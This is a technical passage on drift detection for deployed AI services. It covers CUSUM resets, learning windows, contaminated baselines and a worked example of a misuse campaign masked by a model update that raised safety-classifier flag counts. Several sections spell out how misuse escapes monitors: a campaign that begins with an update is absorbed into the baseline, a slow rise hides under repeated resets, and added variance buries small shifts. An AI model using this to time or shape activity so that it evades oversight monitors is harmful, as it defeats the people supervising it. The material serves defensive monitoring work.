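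In one of their simulations, the data stayed at one level for 500 observations and then rose by one standard deviation. The detector, with an average run length of at least 1,000, took about 17 observations on average to catch the rise. Siegmund's formula gives about 10 for the CUSUM above, which is given the baseline. The comparison is rough because this detector looks for changes in both directions and its true average run length may be well above 1,000. The added delay from not having a known baseline is therefore fairly small when the detector has a long record to learn from, but a detector that has just restarted has no such record.

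### One false alarm ever, or one per thousand observations

Average run length limits how often false alarms occur. A detector with a finite average run length will certainly raise one eventually. A stricter guarantee limits the probability that the detector ever raises a false alarm to some level $\alpha$, such as 5%. According to Shin and colleagues, this guarantee makes detection slower, with a delay that typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. *An Accurate Method for Determining the Pre-Change Run-Length Distribution* (2013) describes a criterion between the two, which limits the chance of a false alarm in any run of $m$ successive observations.

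Restarts affect these guarantees differently. If a CUSUM with an average run length of 940 restarts after every false alarm and keeps a correct baseline, it averages one false alarm per 940 observations in the long run. A 5% limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm applies separately to each run, so if a team restarts a detector with this limit after each monthly model update, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year can be as high as $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%.

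The team could keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5% by allowing 2.5% for the first run, 1.25% for the next and so on, but each restart would then require stronger evidence for an alarm than the last. For a monitor that will restart many times, the false-alarm rate is more useful. The stricter limit on the total suits a single period with a clear end, such as the staged release of one model.

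### The blind period

After a changepoint reset, the detector needs some number $m$ of observations to estimate the new baseline. Until then, it has no valid limits for the new level, so an incident that begins and ends in this period raises no alarm of its own.

The obvious remedy is a short learning window, but a short window gives a poor baseline. The mean of $m$ independent observations has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{m}$ standard deviations, which is 0.2 for 25 observations and 0.1 for 100. If the estimated baseline is too low, normal data look elevated and false alarms become more frequent. If it is too high, they become rarer and real shifts take longer to detect. Siegmund's formula shows the size of the effect for the CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, ignoring any error in the estimated standard deviation:

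| Observations in learning window | Between false alarms, baseline one standard error too low | Between false alarms, baseline one standard error too high | To detect a shift of one standard deviation, baseline one standard error too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 200 | 5,700 | 15 |
| 100 | 415 | 2,260 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 720 | 1,230 | 11 |
| Baseline known exactly | 940 | 940 | 10 |

Two teams that follow the same procedure with 25 observations could easily get false alarm rates that differ by a factor of almost thirty, and neither would know its own rate. The average of 200 and 5,700 is far above 940, even though half of such teams would have more false alarms than they planned for. This is how estimated limits can make early false alarms more likely even where the average run length increases, as *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle*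 (2026) notes.

The recommended baseline length depends on the chart. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) compares baselines of 25, 50 and 100 groups of measurements for short production runs and recommends at least 100 when the false alarm rate must be accurate. *CUSUM Average Run Length* (2019) describes the traditional approach as requiring inordinately large samples and discusses "self-starting" charts as an alternative. These charts begin monitoring almost at once and refine their baseline with each observation.

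A self-starting chart has no formal blind period, but it can't detect much in its first few observations either. Saha and Ramdas prove a limit that applies to any detector that doesn't know the baseline and has at most a probability $\alpha$ of ever raising a false alarm. If the data change from distribution $P$ to distribution $Q$ after only $T$ observations, the probability that the detector ever fires is at most

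$$\frac{T \cdot D(P\|Q) + \log 2}{\log(1/\alpha)},$$

where $D(P\|Q)$ measures how different the distributions are and equals 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation in normal data. With $\alpha = 0.001$ and five observations before the change, this comes to 46%. More than half the time, such a detector would never notice the shift, even if it ran for years afterwards. The later data are perfectly consistent with one another, and five earlier observations are too few to show that the level was once different.

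### Contamination

The learning window may also contain the incident. If an incident raises the level by $\delta$ standard deviations for a fraction $p$ of the window, the estimated baseline is too high by $p\delta$. If the incident continues after the window, the level is only $(1-p)\delta$ above that baseline, and $S_t$ tends to climb only if this is larger than $k$.

The CUSUM above normally takes about 10 observations to detect an incident of one standard deviation. If the incident fills half of the window, detection takes 38 observations, and if it fills three quarters, about 140. If it fills the whole window, the detector treats the incident as normal and fires only by chance, about once in 940 observations. This is likely when a misuse campaign begins on the day of a model update and the team uses the update date as its changepoint.

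A longer window dilutes an incident that has ended, but it doesn't help with one that continues, and it lengthens the blind period. A better detector doesn't help either. Saha and Ramdas point out that data from after a change are not enough to rule out that their distribution was the normal one all along. Ruling that out requires the older data, which a changepoint reset discards. The team therefore has to establish that the window is clean by other means, such as reading a sample of the flagged conversations.

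If a detector relearned its baseline during an incident, the level will fall below that baseline when the incident ends, and a detector that also watches for decreases will fire. A sudden drop some time after a reset is therefore a reason to check what was in the learning window. A detector that watches only for increases will miss the drop, and it will also be slow to catch the next incident because its baseline is still too high.

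### Slow drift

Repeated resets can hide a change that no single reset would. Suppose a team resets its monitor every 100 observations and uses the first 50 of each cycle to learn the baseline, while the true level rises by 0.003 standard deviations per observation. At the end of a cycle the level is about 0.23 standard deviations above the baseline, less than the allowance $k = 0.5$, so $S_t$ does not tend to climb. The monitor may still fire in a few cycles, but the deviation at each alarm will be too small to worry anyone. Over 20 cycles, however, the level rises by six standard deviations.

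A CUSUM that kept the first cycle's baseline would have fired by about observation 250, in the third cycle. The slow attack in Helm and colleagues' simulation evaded moving limits in the same way. A team can guard against this with fairly little effort by running a second copy of the detector with the original baseline, or by recording the size of every shift it accepts and capping the total.

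## The four responses applied to one alarm

Detection theory provides formulas for quantifying the four responses. Suppose a classifier flags 400 of 100,000 conversations on a normal day. If the flags are independent, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution with a standard deviation of 20, the square root of its mean. The team sets the alarm limit at 480, four standard deviations above the mean.

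On day 1 the developer updates the model, and the classifier now flags 900 conversations a day, with a standard deviation of 30. The alarm fires and stays on. The team blames the update, and for now we assume they are right. On day 6 a misuse campaign begins and adds 60 flags a day, which brings the average to 960.

These numbers are invented, but similar things happen. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes users' reports of a surge in false positives from the updated classifier released with that model, some on ordinary software development. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* warned that the classifiers for suspicious cyber activity introduced alongside GPT-5.3-Codex might occasionally flag legitimate work, and said that the company was still calibrating them.

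The update makes the campaign harder to detect whatever the team does. Sixty extra flags are three standard deviations when the normal count is 400, but only two when it is 900. With the old model, the campaign would have pushed the count past 480 on about 17% of days, so the team would have waited about six days on average.

Public health agencies face the same problem when they look for outbreaks in counts of hospital visits. In *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*, the algorithms detected 62–85% of simulated outbreaks for a condition that averaged 2 visits a day, but only 11–28% for one that averaged 60.

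### Shelving or acknowledging the alarm

If the team shelves the alarm for seven days, nobody receives a page from it until day 8, when it returns as it would have without the campaign. An engineer comparing counts sees about 960 on day 8 against 900 on day 1, but with ordinary traffic the later of two days exceeds the earlier by that much about one time in thirteen. Averages are more informative, because the mean for days 6 to 8 is 60 above the mean for days 1 to 5, which is 2.7 times the standard error of the difference. Shelving preserves this evidence, but somebody has to plot the daily counts to find it.

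If the team acknowledges the alarm and it re-arms only below 480, it will not fire again while the new model is running, because the count on an ordinary day would have to fall 14 standard deviations below the mean to re-arm it. Even if the campaign added 5,000 flags a day, the alarm would not fire unless the team had a separate rule to re-alert when the count rises. If the team returned to the old model, the count would fall to about 460, and the alarm would soon re-arm and could catch the campaign as it would have done before the update.

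### Raising the limit to 1,020

A team that recalibrates by the original rule sets the new limit four standard deviations above 900, at 1,020. The standing alarm clears, and false alarms should come less than once in fifty years. But the campaign pushes the count past 1,020 on only about 2.6% of days, so the alarm takes an average of 38 days to fire. By then the classifier has flagged almost 2,300 of the campaign's conversations. The chance of catching the campaign within 30 days is about 55%.

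Most of this delay comes from setting the limit at four standard deviations above the mean. Lowering it to 990, which is three standard deviations above the mean, raises the daily chance of detection to about 16% and cuts the average wait to six days. It also causes a false alarm about every two years, which most teams would presumably accept.

The recalibrated alarm detects large incidents well. A campaign that added 200 flags a day would have about a 99% chance of setting it off on the first day.

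A developer can also change the classifier so that it produces fewer flags, instead of raising the limit on the count. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes such an update. The company launched the model with very broad classifiers that blocked many almost certainly benign requests, and later moved the boundary to let more of them through. In the example, a better classifier might bring the count back toward 400, which would also reduce the random variation that hides the campaign. The team would need to check that the new boundary still catches the campaign's requests.

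### Resetting a CUSUM to the new level

Suppose the team instead resets a CUSUM, the running sum described in the previous section, and knows that the new normal level is 900. With the same settings as before, the allowance is 15 flags a day and the threshold is 150.

During the campaign the sum grows by about 45 a day. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives 4.01 as the average number of observations needed to detect a shift of this size, so the alarm starts around day 9, after the campaign has produced about 240 flags. False alarms occur about once every 940 days, or once every 465 if the team also runs a CUSUM for decreases.

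The team could tune the detector more closely to this campaign by raising the allowance to 30 flags, half the expected shift. The alarm level for one false alarm per 1,000 days would then be about 80 flags, according to a table in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides (Bourazas, 2026). The average delay would fall to 3.3 days, but this small gain depends on guessing the campaign's size in advance.

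Investigators can also use a CUSUM to estimate when a change began and what the new level is. Bourazas estimates the start as the day after the sum was last zero. The textbook chapter estimates the new level by dividing the sum by the number of days since it was last zero, then adding the result to the baseline plus the allowance. For example, if the sum reaches 180 on the fourth day and the baseline plus the allowance is 915, the estimate is 915 + 180/4 = 960.

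The single-day limit is better at catching a large, sudden campaign. The limit of 1,020 catches an extra 200 flags on the first day 99% of the time, compared with about 85% for the CUSUM. Both the slides and the textbook chapter note that practitioners often run the two kinds of chart together, and an AI team needs almost no extra resources to add the second.

### Learning the new level from seven days of data

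The four-day figure assumes the team knows the new level. If the team instead estimates it from days 1 to 7, five of which average 900 flags and two 960, the baseline comes out at 917. The campaign is then only 43 flags above the baseline, and the CUSUM takes about six days to detect it. Detection starts on day 8, after the learning period, so the alarm comes around day 13. With a head start of half the threshold, the delay falls to three to four days, because the campaign is already under way when detection starts.

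Most of the protections statisticians have developed against contaminated baselines do little here. *Application of Robust Estimators in Shewhart S-Charts* (2018) finds that estimators that give less weight to unusual values perform better than conventional ones when contamination is heavy. The median is the simplest such estimator, but the two campaign days are not very unusual, and the median of the seven days would still be about 914. *Syndromic Surveillance Using Veterinary Laboratory Data* describes a way to automatically filter suspected outbreaks out of the baseline. A filter that removed days above 1,020 would probably remove neither of the campaign days.

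A guard band would work better here. *Outbreak detection algorithms for seasonal disease data* defines it as a gap between the baseline and the period under test. With a two-day gap, the team would test day 8 against days 1 to 5, which are clean. The baseline must then stay fixed, because a moving one would include data from the campaign when the team tested day 9. The team could not have known that two days was the right gap, but leaving out the latest data does little harm.

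Even a week of ordinary days gives a poor estimate of the baseline, because the seven-day average has a standard error of 11 flags. A baseline set 11 flags too low produces a false alarm about every 67 days, while one set 11 flags too high produces one about every 90 years.

Gandy and Kvaløy (2011) show in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* that this error matters even with 1,000 past observations. They raise the threshold until the detector has at least the intended time between false alarms in, say, 90% of cases. They find the new threshold by bootstrapping, which means drawing many artificial baselines from the estimated distribution and calculating how far the threshold would have to move for each.

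With seven days of baseline data, the added detection delay is large, although Gandy and Kvaløy describe it as modest. To guarantee 940 days between false alarms with 90% probability, the team would have to raise the threshold from 150 flags to about 760. Detecting the campaign would then take about 17 days instead of four, even if the estimated baseline were exactly right. With 100 days of baseline data, the same guarantee would add only about one day, but a team that resets after every monthly update will never have that much data.

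### If the counts vary more than expected

All these calculations use a standard deviation of 30, the smallest that independent flags would produce. Real traffic also varies with weekdays, holidays and the habits of large customers, so suppose the true standard deviation is 60.

If the team doesn't notice and keeps its settings, the CUSUM still detects the campaign in about four days, but false alarms come about every 27 days instead of every 940. Estimating the standard deviation helps only if the team has enough data. *Nonparametric Cusum Charts for Angular Data* (2017) cites a realistic case in which a CUSUM with an estimated variance missed its intended false-alarm interval by a factor of about a hundred.

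If the team knows that the standard deviation is 60 and doubles the allowance and threshold to match, the campaign amounts to a shift of only one standard deviation. Detection then takes about 10 days from a clean baseline, or about 19 days plus the learning period from the contaminated baseline of 917.

Recalibration is affected more. Four standard deviations above 900 is now 1,140, a limit the campaign would cross about once in two years. If the team leaves the limit at 1,020, the campaign crosses it on 16% of days, but ordinary traffic also crosses it about once in 44 days.

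Correlation between days can also make false alarms more frequent, because a high count on Monday is often followed by a high count on Tuesday. In an example from Bourazas, half of each day's deviation carries over to the next, and a CUSUM designed to average 200 observations between false alarms averages only 38. The usual remedy is to predict each day's count from earlier days and monitor the prediction errors.

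### If part of the first rise was real

So far the team's diagnosis has been correct. Now suppose the update added only 400 flags a day and the other 100 come from a separate misuse campaign that began on day 1. The total is still 900, so the dashboard looks the same.

Every method that accepts 900 as normal misses these 100 flags. They are included in the average that the team uses to calculate the new limit, and they add nothing to a CUSUM with a baseline of 900. The misuse can continue at the same rate indefinitely, and the classifier will flag 36,500 of its conversations a year without a new alarm. A longer learning period, a guard band and a robust estimator all fail because there are no days without misuse to learn from. Only a CUSUM for decreases would react, two or three days after the misuse ended and the count fell to 800.

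Keeping the old limit does not solve this either, because the alarm fired correctly on day 1 and the team misread it. But if the team shelved the alarm, it returns on day 8 and gives them another chance to ask what the extra 500 flags contain. Recalibrating or resetting removes that reminder.

The team needs information from outside the daily count. If it had run the new model on recorded requests before release and predicted 800 flags a day, the observed 900 would have been 3.5 standard deviations above the prediction. Reading some of the flagged conversations would also help. A random sample of 30 out of 900 has a 97% chance of including at least one from the campaign, though the reviewer would have to recognize it. Both checks take little enough effort to do before any reset.

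The table compares the four responses for the campaign of 60 flags a day, with a standard deviation of 30.

| Response | What can still fire | Average delay in detecting the campaign | False alarms | What the team loses if its first diagnosis was wrong | When it is defensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelve for seven days | Other monitors, then this alarm on day 8 | No separate detection; the alarm returns on day 8 with or without the campaign | One predictable repeat on day 8 | Up to a week, or more if the team renews the shelving | While someone is investigating and other monitors cover serious misuse |
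| Acknowledge, re-arm below 480 | Only other monitors until the count falls below 480 | Never, while the new model runs | None | Any further warning, however large the incident becomes | When the team will soon return to the old model, or has a rule to re-alert |
| Recalibrate to 1,020 | This alarm, on large single-day rises | 38 days | Less than one in 50 years | Any misuse already included in the 900 | When the team has confirmed the cause and mainly fears large, sudden incidents |
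| Reset a CUSUM to the new level | This alarm, on small lasting rises as well as large ones | 4 days from a known baseline; 6 days after a learning period of days 1 to 7 | One in 940 days from a known baseline; unpredictable after seven days of learning | Any misuse already included in the baseline, and warning of incidents during the learning period | When the team has confirmed the cause, read a sample of flags, and has a long record or an independent forecast |

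## Tests of drift detectors on simulated and recorded data

The CUSUM in the worked example requires knowing the normal level and the amount of random variation, and real teams rarely know either. Researchers have built detectors that need less information and tested them on simulated streams and recorded data. The tests measure how often a detector fires when nothing has changed and how soon it fires after a change. Most of them end at the alarm, so they provide much less information about the days that follow.

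### False alarms from common detectors

A standard drift detector compares each new batch of data with a reference sample and raises an alert if the two differ enough. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, examines how often five common detectors fire falsely under continuous monitoring. One is the population stability index, or PSI, which sorts the data into bins and compares the share in each:

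$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the new batch in bin $i$ and $q_i$ the share of the reference sample. The other detectors are KS, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, two distance measures called MMD and LSDD, and adversarial validation, which trains a classifier to distinguish new data from old.

PSI gave false alarms very often on small batches and became much steadier above about 200 samples. This is because random differences between the shares of data in each bin always add to the PSI total. With ten equally full bins, a large reference sample and an alert limit of 0.1, a common rule of thumb, a batch of 50 with no drift would exceed the limit about 80% of the time and a batch of 200 about 2% of the time. KS, MMD and LSDD fluctuated at every batch size but were more reliable than PSI on small batches.

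False alarms also add up across features. If a team checks 20 independent features and accepts a 5% false-alarm rate on each, at least one will give a false alarm on 64% of checks. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed rate by the number of tests, here to 0.25% per feature. In the study this reduced false alarms but often made the detectors miss real changes.

*When Your Model Stops Working* compares a new detector, PITMonitor, with seven from the open-source library river, all on their default settings. FriedmanDrift, a generator of artificial prediction problems, produced 10,000 streams, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after it. Four of the seven library detectors fired before the change in at least 90% of the streams. The best of the seven, ADWIN, which adjusts the length of the window it examines, did so in 0.9%. Tuning would presumably have helped the others,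 but a team that used one of the four with its defaults would probably have had a false alarm before any change.

Each run in this test stops at the first alarm, so a false alarm before the change counts as a missed change. The KSWIN detector fired early in 97.1% of streams and detected the abrupt change in the remaining 2.9%. If someone had re-armed it after each false alarm, it might have fired on most of the real changes too, but perhaps among so many false alarms that nobody would have noticed them.

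### Adapting to harmless changes

Even a detector with few false alarms can fire on a real change that does no harm. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector of the same name that tries to ignore such changes. It starts from a method that Vovk and colleagues proposed in 2021 for deciding when to retrain a deployed model. That method raises an alarm when the data no longer look like draws from a single distribution. Such an alarm alone is a poor reason to retrain, because the data can change without the model getting worse. The paper gives the example of a hospital model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the hospital starts to see more young adults, the inputs change, but the model had plenty of young adults in its training data and their risk is easier to predict.

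The older method works as follows. Each observation has an input and, later, a true outcome, and the detector measures the size of the model's error. It then calculates a p-value, the share of errors in a calibration set (a record of normal performance) that are at least as large as the new one. If nothing has changed, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. As in the betting game behind e-detectors, a gambler bets against this, and each bet multiplies the gambler's money by

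$$h(p) = 1 + \epsilon\,(p - 0.5), \qquad \epsilon \in \{-1, 0, 1\}.$$

With $\epsilon = -1$, the gambler bets on small p-values, which correspond to large errors. A p-value of 0.1 multiplies the money by 1.4, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. As long as nothing has changed, the bets are fair, so the money is a martingale and has at most a $1/c$ chance of ever reaching $c$ times the starting amount. An alarm set at 100 times the starting amount therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely.

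WATCH runs two of these martingales side by side:

1. The input martingale ignores outcomes. It scores each new input by its distance from the most similar earlier one, so it grows when unfamiliar inputs arrive.
2. The main martingale uses the model's errors, as in the older method.
3. When the input martingale passes a threshold, WATCH begins to adapt. It trains a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones and uses the classifier to estimate how much more common each kind of input has become.
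4. The main martingale then gives the calibration examples weights to match. If young patients are now twice as common, past errors on young patients count double, and WATCH compares new errors with what the model should produce on the new mix of patients.
5. If the main martingale still reaches its own threshold, WATCH raises an alarm.

The combination of high and low martingales indicates the cause. If only the input martingale is high, the inputs have changed harmlessly. If both are high, the inputs have changed too much for WATCH to adapt. If only the main martingale is high, the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, for example because a new strain of infection affects children more severely.

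Prinster and colleagues compared WATCH with the older method on recorded data with artificial shifts. In a survey of medical spending, they shifted the data toward younger, better-educated patients after the first 500 of 3,000 test observations. The model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, so the shift was harmless. The older method raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. On mildly corrupted images, WATCH raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as the older method.

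To create harmful changes, the researchers altered the outcomes themselves. When the probability of ever raising a false alarm was limited to 1%, WATCH fired after an average of 116 observations on the medical data, 190 on bicycle rentals and 173 on superconductors. A method that tracks the error rate directly needed 537, 603 and 803 observations. The gap mostly disappears under the looser guarantee of one false alarm per 20,000 observations, with delays of 102 and 111 on the medical data. The older martingale was as fast as WATCH on these data, so the benefit of adapting is fewer unnecessary alarms.

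### When adaptation absorbs harm

WATCH treats a change as harmless if the model's predictions remain as reliable as before, but an AI safety team may need a different definition of harmless. Suppose the team uses WATCH to monitor a classifier that predicts whether a reviewer would judge a request harmful. A misuse campaign then sends thousands of harmful requests of a kind that used to be rare. If the classifier is as accurate on these as it was before, WATCH adapts to the new mix and raises no alarm. This is correct for the classifier, but the service is under attack. The input martingale would rise, so the team should treat that rise as an alarm in its own right.

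The diagnosis can also be wrong when two things change at once. If new users arrive on the same day that a model update changes how inputs relate to outcomes, both martingales rise, and the rule attributes the alarm to the inputs alone. This is common in AI services, and separating the two causes requires experiments on the service itself.

WATCH also depends on its classifier. In a simulated example, it adapted to a change in the inputs when it used a neural network, but fired on the same change when it used a simple classifier that could not tell the new inputs from the old. The false-alarm guarantee weakens once adaptation begins, because every later p-value relies on the same fixed calibration set. Prinster and colleagues show that the guarantee then requires either fresh calibration data for each observation or a calibration set large enough to represent normal errors almost exactly.

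### Changes after a long quiet period

PITMonitor is for models that predict a whole probability distribution. For each outcome, it takes the probability the model gave to that value or anything lower. If a model gave a 90% chance that a delivery would take at most five days and it took exactly five, the result is 0.9. For a well-calibrated model, these results spread evenly between 0 and 1, while for an overconfident model they cluster near 0 and 1.

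PITMonitor tests whether this pattern stays the same, whatever it was at the start. A model that was overconfident from the first day therefore never sets it off. If the developer fixes the overconfidence, the results spread out, so PITMonitor also fires on improvements. A histogram of the results before and after the alarm shows whether the model's calibration improved or worsened.

In the FriedmanDrift test, PITMonitor raised a false alarm before the change in 3.8% of streams, within its 5% limit. It took an average of 77 observations to detect an abrupt change and 189 to detect a gradual one. ADWIN took 27 for each and raised fewer false alarms. ADWIN, the simpler detector, was better on these data, but its false-alarm rate has no guarantee beyond the test's 2,500 observations.

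PITMonitor also estimates when the change began, which a team needs for a changepoint reset. The estimate was off by an average of 1.2 observations for the abrupt change and 6.8 for the gradual one. A third kind of change began in a small region of the inputs and expanded in two later jumps. PITMonitor took 1,919 observations to detect it, compared with 115 for ADWIN. Its estimate of the start was off by an average of 1,839 observations, because it tends to pick the strongest phase of the change. A team investigating a misuse campaign that grew this way would search its logs around the wrong date and might blame an update made around then.

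A change is harder for PITMonitor to catch after a long quiet period. The detector ranks each new result among all earlier ones and bets according to a histogram of past ranks. If 2,500 quiet observations come before the change, the next 100 make up about 4% of the histogram, so they have barely shifted the bets toward the new pattern. After 25,000 quiet observations, they make up 0.4%. The new results also join the ranking, so similar results gradually look ordinary. The evidence may fade before the bets have won enough to set off an alarm.

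The way PITMonitor divides its money makes this worse. As in an e-detector, a new gambler starts at every observation, but the one who starts at observation $t$ receives only $1/(t(t+1))$ of the total stake. To set off the alarm alone, the gambler who starts at observation 100 must multiply their share about 200,000 times, and the one who starts at observation 2,500 must multiply theirs 125 million times. Because winnings compound, the later gambler needs only about 50% more evidence. Emptying the histogram periodically, as the paper proposes, would help with the first problem. All the test streams had the same quiet period, so the test doesn't show how quickly sensitivity falls as that period grows. A monitor on a stable AI system could easily run for much longer than 2,500 observations without an alarm.

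### Alarming on estimated harm

A monitor that fires only when the model's losses rise would avoid alarms about improvements and harmless shifts. The obstacle is that measuring losses takes correct answers, which usually come from people. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* reduces the number of answers needed by having a second model supply labels. At each step, the researchers used one example with a true label and 15 without. In its simplest form, the estimated loss is

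$$\hat{R} = \underbrace{\text{average loss on the 15}}_{\text{model's labels}} + \underbrace{\text{loss on the one}}_{\text{true label}} - \underbrace{\text{loss on the one}}_{\text{model's label}}.$$

On average, the last two terms correct for the labeling model's mistakes, so the estimate is unbiased even if the model is poor. A poor model makes the estimate noisier, though, which delays the alarm.

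In one test, the researchers gradually added noise to a classifier's input images. The classifier's true average loss passed the limit at step 600, and the monitor fired at about step 760. A monitor that used only true labels fired at about 800, and one that used no true labels never fired during the test. In another test, a small language model answered exam-style questions that became harder at step 200. Its true average loss passed the limit at step 280. The monitor fired at about 500, and the one that used only true labels fired at 530. With a stronger labeling model, GPT-4.1, the monitor fired at about 450.

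False alarms stayed below the 15% target in a version of the question test that contained no harm. The delay tests generally allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and their delays would be longer at the 1% allowed in the WATCH tests.

The monitor averages losses since monitoring began, so a long period of low losses before a shift delays the alarm. In the question test, the questions became harder after 200 steps, and the average passed the limit 80 steps later. If the loss jumped to a new constant level, that level must have been above normal by 3.5 times the tolerance. Had the same jump come after 1,000 steps, the true average would have taken 400 steps to pass the limit, before any delay from estimating it. The average also recovers slowly. If the team repaired the model at step 500, the average would stay over the limit until step 1,050, and the alarm would stay on for a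 working model unless the team restarted the average.

An average over all users is also a poor measure of rare, serious harm. The misuse campaign in the worked example added 60 flagged conversations to 100,000. On a loss scale from 0 to 1, they could raise the average by at most 0.0006, which is probably far below any tolerance a team would set.

### Learning what has changed

The detectors described so far measure a quantity chosen in advance. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that learns what to measure as data arrive. This suits text and images, which can change in too many ways to list beforehand.

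At each step, a gambler uses the past data to guess when and how the stream changed, and picks a function $f_t$ that should be higher after that change. For restaurant reviews, the function might estimate how strongly a review resembles those that mention the atmosphere. The return $r_t$ is the function's value on the next observation minus its average over 30 calibration examples from before monitoring. The gambler's money is then

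$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})(1 + 0.5\,r_t), \qquad M_0 = 0,$$

which has the same form as the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic. The gambler can change the function at any time but has to pick it before the next observation arrives. If the calibration average were exact, no strategy could win on average while nothing had changed. With a finite calibration set this holds only approximately, and Zhou and colleagues prove that the average run length approaches its target as the set grows.

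The researchers tested several ways of picking the function. One trains a classifier on embeddings, which are numerical representations of text or images. Another has a language model propose yes-or-no questions about the data, and an ensemble averages the two. The comparison detectors used fixed measures, and the researchers gave one of them a short description of the correct change to look for.

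In the restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%, and the version with yes-or-no questions fired first. In the bird photographs, the share with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64% in one set of streams, and the share with white crowns from 30% to 95% in another. The ensemble was fastest on both sets of bird streams. The fixed detector with the correct description was slow on the reviews, which suggests that even a team that expects a particular change may struggle to write a good monitor for it.

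The remaining test used recorded data from a deployed generative AI scribe that drafts clinical notes for doctors at the University of California, San Francisco. The streams came from the 60 days before and after a known model update in the rheumatology department, and included the doctors' edits. All the versions that learned what to measure detected the change substantially faster than the fixed detectors. Answers to the yes-or-no questions showed that doctors were making fewer edits to restructure the notes or remove unnecessary content. Many rheumatologists also reported that the notes had improved.

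The detectors had therefore fired on what was largely an improvement, and the questions helped the hospital's AI team to see this. Such an explanation is useful for a standing alarm because the team can compare it with the expected effects of the update. But the questions come from the topics whose frequency changed most, and the detector selects at most four changed features at a time, so they might miss a small misuse campaign that began alongside a large update. The test did not check this, since the researchers did not plant a separate incident in the scribe data.

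The results probably look somewhat better than they would in use, for two reasons. First, a run in which a detector never fires counts as an alarm at the end of the stream, which understates the delays of slow detectors. Second, false alarms were on target only on average. A monitor with an unlucky set of 30 calibration examples may fire much more often than average, as may a CUSUM whose baseline comes from a short learning window.

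### After the first alarm

The table compares the four detectors. The delays come from different data and different false-alarm limits, so readers can't use them to rank the detectors.

| Study | Data and change | False alarms | Average delay | What happens after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prinster and colleagues | Three recorded tables with altered outcomes | At most a 1% chance of ever firing falsely, by design | 116 to 190 observations | One version restarts its sum; the tests report only the delay to one alarm |
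| *When Your Model Stops Working* | Simulated streams with abrupt, gradual and expanding changes | 3.8% of streams | 77, 189 and 1,919 observations | The run stops, and the detector estimates when the change began |
| *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* | Questions for a language model that become harder | Below a 15% target | About 220 steps after the true average passed the limit | The operator may stop or retrain the model; the test ends |
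| Zhou and colleagues | Reviews, bird photographs and notes from an AI scribe | At or below the target rate in tests without a change | Shorter than for most fixed detectors | The team has to reset the monitor; the test ends |

Of these restarts, only the one in WATCH is defined in full. A Shiryaev-Roberts sum starts again from the time of each alarm. What happens next depends on the calibration set, which WATCH handles differently for different kinds of change. While the inputs look normal, WATCH adds each new observation to the set. If only the outcomes have changed, the larger errors will gradually become part of the record of normal performance, and the restarted detector should stop firing even if the harm continues. If the inputs have changed, WATCH freezes the set when it begins to adapt, so a shift it can't adapt to should set off the restarted detector repeatedly. These predictions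 follow from the design, but the published experiments don't test them.

Naveed and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Software largely automates observing a system, detecting problems and reporting them, while investigation and response still depend heavily on people. Nine of the sources evaluate monitoring in live production, and another 24 evaluate it only offline or under controlled conditions. Much of the evidence for generative AI consists of vendors' claims. Naveed and colleagues list better corrective responses among the priorities for research.

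Helm and colleagues' simulation is closer to what a team with a standing alarm needs, because it kept running while the limits moved, in effect making a small reset at every step. Researchers could test a single reset similarly by imposing a harmless update, letting the detector fire, applying one of the four responses and then introducing a smaller, harmful change. They would measure the time to the next useful alarm and count the false alarms in the meantime. The scribe data would suit this test. Researchers could calibrate a new monitor on the first 30 notes after the update, insert a known fault into some of the later notes, and see whether the monitor fires.

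## Telling a model update from a change in user traffic

A drift detector can show that something has changed, and WATCH can also suggest a cause, but its diagnosis fails when a new model and new users arrive on the same day. A team has to run an experiment to separate their effects. The flag rate depends on the requests, the AI system that answers them and the monitor that scores the result, so a good test changes one of these and holds the other two constant. In the worked example, flags rose from 400 to 900 a day per 100,000 conversations after a model update, and the team blamed the update without running any test.

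### The change log

The easiest check is to compare the estimated date when the flags began to rise with the team's record of changes. The date of the alarm is less useful because a CUSUM can fire days after the rise begins. If nobody changed anything around the start of the rise, a change in traffic is the more likely cause. If an update went out that day, it may be the cause, but a misuse campaign could have begun on the same day.

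A staged release gives better evidence. If the developer moves 10% of users to the new model on Monday and the rest on Thursday, an update that adds 500 flags a day at full scale should add about 50 a day until Thursday and 500 a day after that. A campaign that happened to begin on Monday is unlikely to produce the same two-step rise.

The log contains only the changes that somebody thought to record. It is least reliable for teams that build on another company's model, because that company may change the model without telling them.

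### A fixed set of prompts

The team can also send a fixed set of prompts to the live service every day and score the answers with the same monitor. Users don't affect the flag rate on these prompts, so a rise means that the service or the monitor has changed. If this rate stays level while the rate on real traffic rises, users' requests have probably changed.

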